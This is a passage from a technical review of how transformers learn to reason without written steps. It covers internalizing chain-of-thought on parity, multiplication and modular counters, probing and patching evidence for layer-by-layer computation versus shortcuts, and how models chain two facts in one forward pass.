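Few trained models would match the slow procedure on every input. A looser version of the definition requires only that the model's average loss differ from the slow procedure's by at most *ε* on a given distribution of inputs. GPT-2 Small scored 11 points lower on GSM8K after stepwise internalization than with written steps, so *ε* would have to be at least 0.11 if the loss is the share of wrong answers. Because this version compares averages, two models could satisfy it even if they fail on different problems.

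Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can internalize parity exactly. They use bits of 0 and 1, and their chain lists the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all *k*. Training removes these entries from the left, one per phase.

The single layer adds up the input bits with adjustable weights, then applies a fixed zigzag function that equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. In the first phase, the model's first output is the parity of one secret bit, so the layer has to find only that bit. Once training removes this output, the first remaining output is the parity of two secret bits, one of which the layer already includes. Each later phase adds one more secret bit. By the end, the sum includes all the secret bits, and the zigzag function gives the answer directly. Each phase needs a number of steps proportional to *n* and a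 little more than *n*<sup>3</sup> examples, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

In the resulting network, the *k* written steps become *k* weights in a single layer, whereas the tree version uses a separate layer for each level. A model can therefore internalize a long chain without having a layer for each step.

This proof also relies on simplifications, most importantly the zigzag, which already contains most of the necessary information about parity. The theorem guarantees the right answer on every input, but the models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on related tasks often did worse on unusual inputs. They think this is mainly because the models also had to learn the equivalent of the zigzag.

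The same researchers also found that removal may not have to be gradual. They used a fixed mixture of examples, with chains of every length from none to full, to train a transformer to keep a running total that wraps around. Each example included a hint about how long the answer should be, and the trained model could answer directly or write out the whole chain, depending on the hint. Training on a mixture also worked for a simple feedforward network learning the parity of 12 secret bits out of 25 with 10% of labels flipped, where training on answers alone failed.

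If this holds more widely, the model needs to train on chains of intermediate length, and their order is a matter of convenience. That would fit Deng and colleagues' finding that deleting tokens too fast ruins the training. Under their schedule, the model never trains on the longer chains again, so any step it has not learned in time is lost, whereas a mixture keeps those chains available. The mixture-trained model also did better on unusual inputs when it wrote out its full chain, which a model trained by gradual removal can no longer do. These tasks are small and artificial, though, and it is unclear whether a mixture would have worked for nine-digit multiplication.

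### Inside a network that learned to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained by stepwise internalization, without any of the simplifications in the proofs. The network had two layers with four attention heads each (a head is a separate copy of the attention mechanism, with its own weights). They trained it from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplications, deleting eight tokens of the chain per epoch, and it got every test problem right. When trained on answers alone, the same network and a 12-layer one each got about 1% right.

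Direct training does not always fail this badly. Deng and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2 Small, used ten times as many examples, and reached 29% on four-digit problems. Bai and colleagues also cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95%.

To see what the network has to do, number the digits of the two factors from the lowest upwards, as *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> and so on, and *b*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> and so on. Digit *c<sub>k</sub>* of the answer depends on a column total *ĉ<sub>k</sub>*, which includes the carry *r*<sub>*k*−1</sub> from the column before:

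$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the column totals are 8, 10 and 4, which give the digits 8 0 4. With four-digit factors, the middle digits are much harder. The fourth digit, *c*<sub>3</sub>, depends on 10 of the 16 products of single digits, four of them directly and six through the carry.

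The trained network handles this by storing partial results at earlier positions. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about that pair at the current position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

The digit *c*<sub>2</sub> depends directly on the pairs *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>. The network stores *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> at the position of *b*<sub>0</sub>, and *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> at the position of *b*<sub>2</sub>. It stores *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>, which it needs for the carry, at the position of *c*<sub>0</sub>, a digit of the answer it has already written.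 The calculation is spread over several forward passes, even though the network writes no intermediate steps.

In its final layer, the network also represents the digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The coordinates come from a few sine and cosine waves, which suit arithmetic that wraps around at 10. The directly trained network showed no such pattern.

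The evidence for this mechanism is good but incomplete. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor, the middle digits of the internalized network's output responded as they should, while the directly trained network missed some of these dependencies. Probes could also read the column totals much more accurately from the internalized network. But the researchers inferred how the network stores and retrieves pairs from its attention patterns, without patching the stored information.

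The directly trained network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later *c*<sub>2</sub>, but it never learned *c*<sub>3</sub> to *c*<sub>6</sub>. By then, only these digits were still producing gradients, yet their loss stopped falling because the network was stuck at a setting from which small changes no longer helped. This failure differs from the one in parity, where the gradient carries almost no information about the target from the start.

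Bai and colleagues could repair this without any written steps. They attached a simple linear predictor to two of the attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the correct column total for each digit. The full loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2,$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the answer, *λ* sets the weight of the addition, and *z<sub>k</sub><sup>h</sup>* is the prediction from head *h* for digit *k*. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99%. What it had lacked was a training signal about the intermediate results, and written steps are only one way to provide it. The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which intermediate results matter.

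Later work suggests that the format of the problem matters too. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications with answers only. In the usual format, the only run got 1% right. With a space between the digits, three runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%. They suggest that without spaces, the same activation has to represent one digit and predict the next, whereas a space leaves a position free for the prediction. But the spaces also give the model extra positions to compute in, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

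These researchers did use patching. For one of the middle digits, they replaced the activation at the preceding space with one from a problem that had a different carry. The model then wrote the digit that the other carry implied in up to 84% of cases. So a network can learn to carry from answers alone, which makes the failure on multiplication look less fundamental than the one on parity.

Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the distant dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. On a two-dimensional grid, every step of binary multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to 6 bits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 bits without error. But the grid already contains all the products of single bits, the training data included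 the correct next state at every step, and the network ran for 4,106 steps on the longest numbers. The result strongly supports the argument about representation, but it provides little evidence about multiplying without intermediate steps.

### How far this carries over to language

In parity and multiplication, unlike in most language tasks, the relevant positions never change. The secret bits are in the same places in every example, and *c*<sub>2</sub> always depends on the same pairs of digits. When Bai and colleagues averaged their network's attention over 1,000 problems, it still picked out individual pairs, so the network seems to use nearly the same attention pattern every time. In a word problem, the numbers that belong together depend on what the sentences mean. A model has to work out which numbers to combine for each question, and none of the proofs cover that.

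Deciding what to remove is also harder with a paragraph of reasoning, which lacks the clear levels of parity's tree. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* acknowledges that using its schedule on a large language model would require some rule of thumb for dividing the chain into stages.

An experiment on two quite different tasks shows how much the task matters. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a copy of itself that could see part or all of a written chain. On GSM8K, the original model scored 94% when it reasoned at length, using about 2,300 tokens, and 86% with its reasoning mode off, using about 260. After training with the whole chain hidden, it scored about 92% with roughly an eighth of the tokens it had used for long reasoning, or about as many as with reasoning off. That is enough to write a short worked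 solution, so the result does not show that the model solved the problems in its activations.

The other task was graph colouring, which means assigning a colour to each point in a network so that no two connected points match. The original model scored 92% with long reasoning and 29% with its reasoning mode off. With the whole chain hidden, the trained model wrote only about 70 tokens and scored 12%. With 30% to 70% of the chain hidden, it scored four or five points higher than the original did with long reasoning and wrote about half to two-thirds as much.

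Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalization is not feasible for graph colouring. That may be too strong, because they hid a fixed fraction of the chain throughout each model's training. A model that first learned to do without 30% of the chain, then 50%, then 70%, might have internalized more. The work on parity and multiplication gives reason to test this.

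## Whether an internalized model still carries out the steps

A model that still answers correctly after training has removed its written steps may now carry out those steps in its layers. Under this layer-by-layer hypothesis, each step takes up one or a few layers, and the intermediate results form in their original order from the bottom layers to the top. The shortcut hypothesis is that the model has instead learned a different method that handles many inputs in parallel and gives the same answers on familiar problems.

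The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues analyzed fits the layer-by-layer hypothesis badly. The written steps in its training went through the second factor one digit at a time, but the trained network seems to collect pairs of digits column by column. The network that learned from column totals, without written steps, collected pairs similarly, but one of its attention heads also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

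### Three ways to run a counter

Much of the research on this question uses semiautomata, because the correct intermediate result is easy to calculate at every step. A semiautomaton consists of a set of states *Q*, a set of input symbols, and a rule *δ* that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A Rubik's Cube is one example, with its arrangements as states and its turns as inputs. A simpler one is the modular counter *C<sub>n</sub>*, which adds each input to its state and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. Suppose the counter *C*<sub>5</sub> starts at 2 and receives the inputs 4, 3, 1 and 4. Going step by step:

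- 2 + 4 = 6, which leaves 1
- 1 + 3 = 4
- 4 + 1 = 5, which leaves 0
- 0 + 4 = 4

Combining the inputs in pairs gives the same answer. Adding 4 and then 3 has the same effect as adding 2, and adding 1 and then 4 has the same effect as adding 0. Together the four inputs add 2, which takes the counter from 2 to 4. Both pairs can be worked out at the same time.

A third method adds everything up first. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 14, which leaves 4.

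Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any semiautomaton by combining its inputs in pairs. Each input stands for a function from states to states, and neighbouring functions can be combined in any grouping if their order stays the same. Each round halves the number of functions, so a sequence of *T* inputs needs about log<sub>2</sub> *T* layers, or 7 for 100 inputs. The feedforward networks need a width at most proportional to |*Q*|<sup>2</sup>, where |*Q*| is the number of states.

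"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" defines a shortcut as a way of simulating a semiautomaton exactly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the input length *T*. Some semiautomata, including all modular counters, have shortcuts whose depth does not depend on *T*. For parity (*C*<sub>2</sub>), one layer is enough, as in the proof with the fixed zigzag function. Without such a function, the feedforward network has to learn the right remainder for each total, and it may make mistakes on totals that were rare in training.

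The three methods should leave different traces in a trained network. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) works out what probes and activation patching should find for very similar methods.

| Method | Layers for 100 inputs | Running states a probe can read after layer *l* | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | about 100 | roughly the first *l* | Sequences with more steps than the network has layers |
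| Combining in pairs | 7 | roughly the first 2<sup>*l*</sup> | Sequences too long for the number of layers |
| Adding everything up, then taking the remainder | 1 or a few | All of them, from the same layer on | Totals that were rare in training |

They then trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. In most experiments they used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model. The share of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, and patching gave the pattern expected if the models combined rearrangements in pairs. They found no evidence that the models simulated the rearrangements step by step.

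Some models also used a heuristic. They first computed whether the rearrangements amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined the rearrangements in pairs to choose among the remaining orders. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. Models without the heuristic were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but every model's accuracy dropped sharply beyond some length, usually close to that of the training sequences. Twelve layers of combining in pairs could in principle handle about 4,000 inputs, so the models had not learned that method in a fully general form.

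### What internalization produces on counters

Li and colleagues trained their models to give the state after every input, without removing any written steps. Tsilivis and colleagues tested internalization itself. Their models received 15, 20 or 25 inputs and had to give the final state. Some models trained on final states alone, some on the full chain of states, and some went through stepwise internalization. The main experiments used four-layer transformers and 30 random seeds per setting. Runs tended either to work well or to stay at chance, so the researchers counted how many got more than 95% of the final states right.

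Training on final states alone failed, but training on the full chain worked. Internalization often worked too, and in some experiments a single layer was enough, so the layer-by-layer method is not necessary. A four-layer network that combines values only two at a time can cover at most 16 inputs, so the four-layer networks that succeeded on 25 inputs must have combined more than two at once in at least one layer.

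The researchers also compared networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters but different shapes. At about 20 million parameters, one had 4 layers with feedforward networks 4,096 units wide, and another had 25 layers with a width of 512. Adding width helped more than adding depth on *C*<sub>7</sub>, *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>13</sub>, even though the deeper network had a layer for every step on 25 inputs to *C*<sub>7</sub>, which should have been ideal for the layer-by-layer method. This is only indirect evidence about the method, because deep, narrow networks can be harder to train for other reasons. The 25-layer networks also had fewer attention heads per layer, and in a separate test on *C*<sub>2</sub>, more heads made internalization more likely to succeed.

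As in multiplication, the order of deletion mattered. On *C*<sub>3</sub>, *C*<sub>5</sub> and *C*<sub>7</sub>, removing states from the beginning of the chain worked about a third of the time, and removing them from the end never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this has to do with where the model makes its largest jump. Removing states from the beginning keeps the jump right after the question, while removing them from the end moves it at every stage.

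### Why prime counters are harder

Counters with a prime number of states were harder to internalize. Internalization succeeded less often for *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>13</sub> than for the larger *C*<sub>14</sub>, *C*<sub>15</sub> and *C*<sub>16</sub>. Widening the feedforward networks from 256 to 2,048 helped, but less for the prime counters.

Tsilivis and colleagues propose an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 3 and by 5 uniquely identify each number from 0 to 14, so a network can add 14 and 9 on *C*<sub>15</sub> by adding their remainders separately. Dividing 14 and 9 by 3 leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Dividing them by 5 leaves 4 and 4, which add up to 8, and dividing that by 5 leaves 3. The only number below 15 with remainders 2 and 3 is 8, the right answer. They proved that a transformer can run such a counter with about log<sub>2</sub>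 *T* layers and a width proportional to the sum of the counter's prime-power factors. That sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for *C*<sub>15</sub> and 11 for *C*<sub>11</sub>.

They conjecture that counters with a more compact representation are easier to learn. This cannot be the whole explanation. Because 16 is a power of a prime, the construction saves nothing on *C*<sub>16</sub>, which should then be harder to learn than *C*<sub>11</sub> or *C*<sub>13</sub>.

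Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar difficulty with primes in a different kind of model, which computes with six hidden vectors between the question and the answer. Their task multiplies the current state by the next input, adds 1, and takes the remainder. With a modulus of 50, the intermediate states were readable on chains of two or three steps, but only the last one or two were readable on longer chains. With the prime modulus 41, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate state was unreadable on long chains.

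In their task, multiplication can erase information. Multiplying by 10 with a modulus of 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the earlier inputs no longer matter and a model can rely mainly on the last few. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except 0 erases nothing. This difference explains their result well, but it cannot explain why prime counters are hard, because addition never erases information, whatever the modulus.

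### Unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the internalized counters on sequences in which large inputs were more common, whereas every input had been equally likely in training. The counters were much less reliable on these sequences than models that wrote out their states. In runs on *C*<sub>3</sub> and *C*<sub>4</sub> with 25 inputs, accuracy on these sequences fell as training removed more states. More layers helped on *C*<sub>2</sub>, but the problem persisted in deeper networks on *C*<sub>3</sub> and *C*<sub>5</sub>.

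This is what one would expect from a network that adds everything up first. For *C*<sub>5</sub> with 25 inputs, the training totals average 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, while the test totals average 80. A network that had to learn a remainder for each total would have almost no training examples with totals near 80. A model that writes its states adds only two small numbers at a time, and its training examples include every possible pair.

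Results from Liu, Ash and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained shallow transformers on 19 semiautomata, giving the correct state after every input, and the best of 20 runs for each was more than 99% accurate on sequences like those in training. But their parity models were less accurate when the share of 1s differed from that in training, and made more mistakes when the number of 1s had been rare in training. Transformers trained to write out their states, with attention that favoured recent tokens, stayed perfectly accurate.

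### Arithmetic with and without a fixed order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found good evidence for the layer-by-layer method in another setting. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of equations, using arithmetic modulo 23. A typical problem is "m=4+9, p=m−6, t=2+p", with *t* as the answer. The training problems had one to five steps, and the model had to answer without writing out the steps.

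When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on problems that long.

Activation patching suggested that the model calculated one step at a time. When the researchers changed the first number, the activations that mattered were mostly at the end of each equation, and they moved to higher layers with each step. The researchers then changed the numbers in the first two equations while keeping the result of the second the same. Swapping activations then had much less effect from the third step on, so the later layers seem to use that result rather than the numbers that produced it. In another test, the researchers limited how far back the model could attend. It failed completely when it could attend only to the current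 equation, and recovered quickly once it could also attend to the previous one.

A model trained on equations in shuffled order did far worse, solving only about 40% of five-step problems even when the test equations came in the right order. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the problem subtracted a variable, as in "p=6−m". On five-step problems in the right order, it got 92% right when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was, and 4% when two were.

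The researchers infer that this model simply adds and subtracts the numbers as written. In the example above, 4 + 9 − 6 + 2 gives 9, which is correct. If the second equation is "p=6−m", the method fails because the 4 and the 9 have to change sign. The model trained on a fixed order varied only slightly on the same kind of test.

Large models from 2024 had the same weakness. When GPT-4o had to answer three-step problems immediately, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

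Network depth may explain why this GPT-2 worked step by step while the models that tracked rearrangements did not. Five steps fit easily into 12 layers, but 100 do not. The four-layer counter networks also had far fewer layers than steps. If so, the number of layers per step may matter more than whether a network ever trained on written steps.

### An early probing study and what came after

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, compared two models on chains of additions and subtractions. One was an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to answer immediately. The other was a 32-layer Mistral 7B that had gone through stepwise internalization on grade-school word problems. For every layer, Yu trained probes to read each intermediate result from the last token of the prompt.

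In Qwen, the probes could read the starting value and the final answer, but when there were several intermediate results, they could read hardly any of them. In Mistral, the intermediate results became readable one after another in successive layers. The second result began to appear at around layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two results.

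Yu also tested both models on problems with the equations in reverse order, and on problems with all values divided by 10.

| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, internalized | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B, internalized | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B, internalized | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
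| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

Yu concluded that ordinary models hardly calculate the intermediate steps and may be relying on experience to guess the answer, but later work suggests this is too strong. In Lin and colleagues' fixed-order model, the activations that mattered were mostly at the end of each equation, so probes on the last token alone could easily miss intermediate results stored at those positions.

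*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also found intermediate results in ordinary models, though on tasks with only two steps. One task was to give the opposite of a word and then capitalize it. For an input like "fast", the intermediate answer "slow" was most readable in the middle layers, before the model produced "Slow". Across four models and 15 such tasks, the steps generally took place in order. Yu's negative finding concerned longer chains, so the two results do not directly conflict.

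Yu's finding about Mistral has held up better, because Lin and colleagues used patching and found the same progression up the layers. But Yu used only probes, so we don't know whether Mistral's answers depended on the results the probes could read.

### Whether a shortcut counts as reasoning

Lin and colleagues conclude that models answering without written steps rely on shortcuts "rather than engaging in true reasoning". On this view, reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that support it. A method that skips these results works only on problems that resemble the training data, as the failures on subtracted variables seem to show.

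The argument confuses two meanings of "shortcut". One is a superficial pattern that happens to work on the training data. The other, which Liu, Ash and colleagues use, is a method that needs fewer layers and still gives the right answer on every sequence. Combining inputs in pairs is a shortcut in this second sense. It produces intermediate results, such as "these two inputs add 2", though they differ from the ones a person would write down.

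The equations can also be solved exactly in parallel. Each one either adds a number to the previous result or subtracts the previous result from a number, so any two neighbouring operations combine into one of the same kind. With shuffled equations, a model would also have to work out the order. The model trained on shuffled equations failed because the rule it learned was incomplete, so its failure does not show that every parallel method would fail.

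A model that works step by step can still be unreliable. Mistral seemed to calculate its intermediate results in order, but its accuracy on three-step problems fell from 78% to 14% when the equations were reversed. In that format, the probes could recover only the starting value.

The order in which a network computes its results is therefore weak evidence of how far its method generalizes. A better test keeps problem length fixed and varies whatever a suspected shortcut would depend on, such as the number of 1s in a parity problem, the total of a counter's inputs, or the number of subtracted variables. A general method should stay accurate throughout. Longer problems are a less clear test because even an exact method can run out of layers, and new positions can also cause errors. When Liu, Ash and colleagues shifted the positions randomly during training, their models did better on longer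 sequences, though still not perfectly.

Probes and patching can help if researchers look for the right intermediate results. A probe for the counter's running state could miss a network that combines inputs in pairs, because some of that network's intermediate results represent the effect of a block of inputs. For the inputs 4 and 3 on *C*<sub>5</sub>, researchers could check whether the network stores the remainder 2 or the raw total 7, then use patching to see whether the answer depends on it. A network that relies on raw totals is more likely than one that relies on remainders to fail when the totals are unusually large.

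## How a model combines two facts in one forward pass

Researchers can calculate every intermediate result in tasks with counters and equations, but many questions people ask a language model depend on facts from its training data. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model needs the facts that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was named Lula.

The model can answer correctly without combining these two facts. Its training data may have mentioned Lula close to the song's title, or the model may have guessed a name that often follows "mother". In latent two-hop reasoning, the model retrieves the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, in its activations and then uses it to retrieve Lula. If the model does this, replacing its internal representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another singer should change the answer to that singer's mother.

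Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, describe how the model likely combines the two facts across its layers. The last token of "Superstition" comes after "the singer of", so the early layers at that position can retrieve Stevie Wonder. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the final token, "is". Later layers at that position then retrieve Lula.

They tested this on similar prompts with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt and checks what the model then describes. The second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder for the copied activation. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the answer at about layer 17.

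### Measuring each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately. They used LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 45,595 prompts covering 52 types of chain, such as "mother of song's singer".

For the first hop, they took the activation *x<sup>l</sup>* at layer *l* and the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and converted it into token probabilities as if *l* were the final layer:

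$$\mathrm{EntRec}^l = \log \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^l)\, W_U\right)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, *W<sub>U</sub>* turns it into a score for every token, and the subscript selects the first token of the singer's name. The researchers then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". If the model identifies whom the phrase describes, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher with the original wording. When the song changed, the original wording gave the higher score at the best layer for 71% of prompts in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the relation changed, the figures were 63% and 76%.

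For the second hop, they moved the activation slightly in the direction that raises this score fastest:

$$\hat x^l(\alpha) = x^l + \alpha \nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}^l$$

They then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B and 61% in the 70B. Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second.

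Both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts in the 7B model, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely between types of chain. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence for the whole pathway in up to 12 of the 52 types, or 23%. They describe these as types where the model uses the pathway in more than 80% of prompts, which is somewhat misleading because they required 80% for each hop alone but only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) for both together. One type that passed in all three models asked for the national anthem of a country that the prompt described indirectly. With the first substitution, both tests succeeded on 66% to 82% of those prompts.

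These tests record only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one, and the pathway they detect may contribute little to the answer. But the researchers looked at one layer at a time, so they could have missed reasoning spread over several.

### Replacing Texas with California

A more direct test is to swap the bridge entity and see how the model's output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin".

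Researchers studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features promoted which others. The Dallas features promoted the Texas features, and the Texas and "capital" features together promoted "Austin". The researchers then tested this in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital.

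For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital.

Besides the two-step path, the researchers found a shortcut that leads to "Austin" without going through Texas. Both paths favour the same answer, and the swap does not show how much each normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California. They also selected this example from their successes, and the tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

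In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) also found both kinds of processing in two-hop questions. Sometimes they could detect the intermediate answer before the model reached the final one, and sometimes they found no trace of it. The direct method, which leaves no detectable intermediate answer, dominated when the step from subject to answer was close to a fixed shift in the model's embedding space, where each word has a vector. A model could then learn the combined relation as if it were a single fact. However, failing to detect an intermediate answer is weaker evidence than a successful swap.

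*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports swapping representations inside a model that takes both images and text, using 40 multi-hop questions about national flags. In one example, replacing the model's representation of the country changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Changing the representation of the capital as well gave better control over the answers. In the Ottawa example, the model writes the capital before the region, so it did not have to complete the whole chain in a single forward pass.

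### First hops that finish too late

A model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. As in the Tesla example, it may complete the first hop only after passing the layers that store the second fact.

Biran and colleagues collected questions that six open models got wrong even though they answered each hop correctly on its own. They left out questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". The bridge entity was still readable in 41% to 78% of the failures, so the first hop had often worked.

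They then used a test called back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the activation at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and insert the saved activation at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the rest of the forward pass continue from there.

The saved information goes through some of the layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. For LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model, the figure was about 57%.

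The result shows that many of these failures did not come from missing knowledge, but it is weaker evidence for their exact cause. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a case counted as a success if any one pair worked, so some successes may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation of every kind, not just another chance to look up the second fact. The timing evidence is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 12 on average in failures and layer 9 in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

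*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found that a late bridge entity can also compete with the answer. Its prompts put the relations in the opposite order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". At the word "mother", the model has not yet read "spouse", so its activations there are the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and its upper layers prepare to output "Maria". In failures in Llama 2 7B, the final position drew on this information at around layer 28, with only four layers left to get from Maria to Leopold. Those layers raised the probability of "Leopold", but they raised the probability of "Maria" more. On 568 questions of this kind, the model gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity 42.4% of the time. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the mother and named the first person's own spouse.

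Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer draw on activations from higher ones. The model first runs normally and saves its activations. A lower layer then computes

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h_s W^q (h_t W^k)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W^v W^o,$$

where *h<sub>s</sub>* contains the lower layer's activations, *h<sub>t</sub>* the saved ones from higher layers, and the four *W* matrices are learned. The number *d′* is the length of the vectors being compared. In ordinary attention, *h<sub>s</sub>* and *h<sub>t</sub>* would come from the same layer. The model adds *B* to the lower layer's input and runs the layers again.

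With back attention at layer 6 and fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B improved from 11.5% to 47.8% on two-hop questions, and Mistral 7B from 8.8% to 40.1%. On the Mozart question, the final position drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as intended. The lower scores seem to come from the original models without fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from training on the question format. A small test avoids this problem because its models were trained from scratch. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8% on sums of two and three numbers. Adding back attention raised this to 93.8%, while a two-layer transformer scored 92.5%. But with the extra run, the model no longer answers in a single forward pass.

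### Why chaining needs a second copy of each fact

If facts are stored in particular layers, a model may need the same fact in two places to answer a two-hop question. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data included each fact on its own, but the two-hop examples used only 95% of the facts.

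The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had got at most 9% of new combinations of those familiar facts right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a late improvement called grokking. But after two million steps, it still had not learned to combine the other 5% of facts with one another.

Activation patching showed that the trained model's lower layers retrieved the bridge entity and stored it at the position of the first relation. From layer 5 upwards, the model combined the bridge entity with the second relation to retrieve the answer. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of every fact used as a second hop, but training provided no incentive to store copies of facts that only ever appeared alone.

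The same account explains why the model eventually stopped memorizing. To memorize every training example, the model would have to store about 274,000 two-hop answers on top of the 40,000 facts, whereas storing every fact twice takes at most 80,000 entries. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, favours the more compact solution. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as did more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, the model got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data.

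Comparison questions, such as which of two people is younger, turned out differently. Neither age lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both ages at once, each at that person's position. The upper layers then only have to compare them, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. The model learned this method through grokking too, and it also worked for facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

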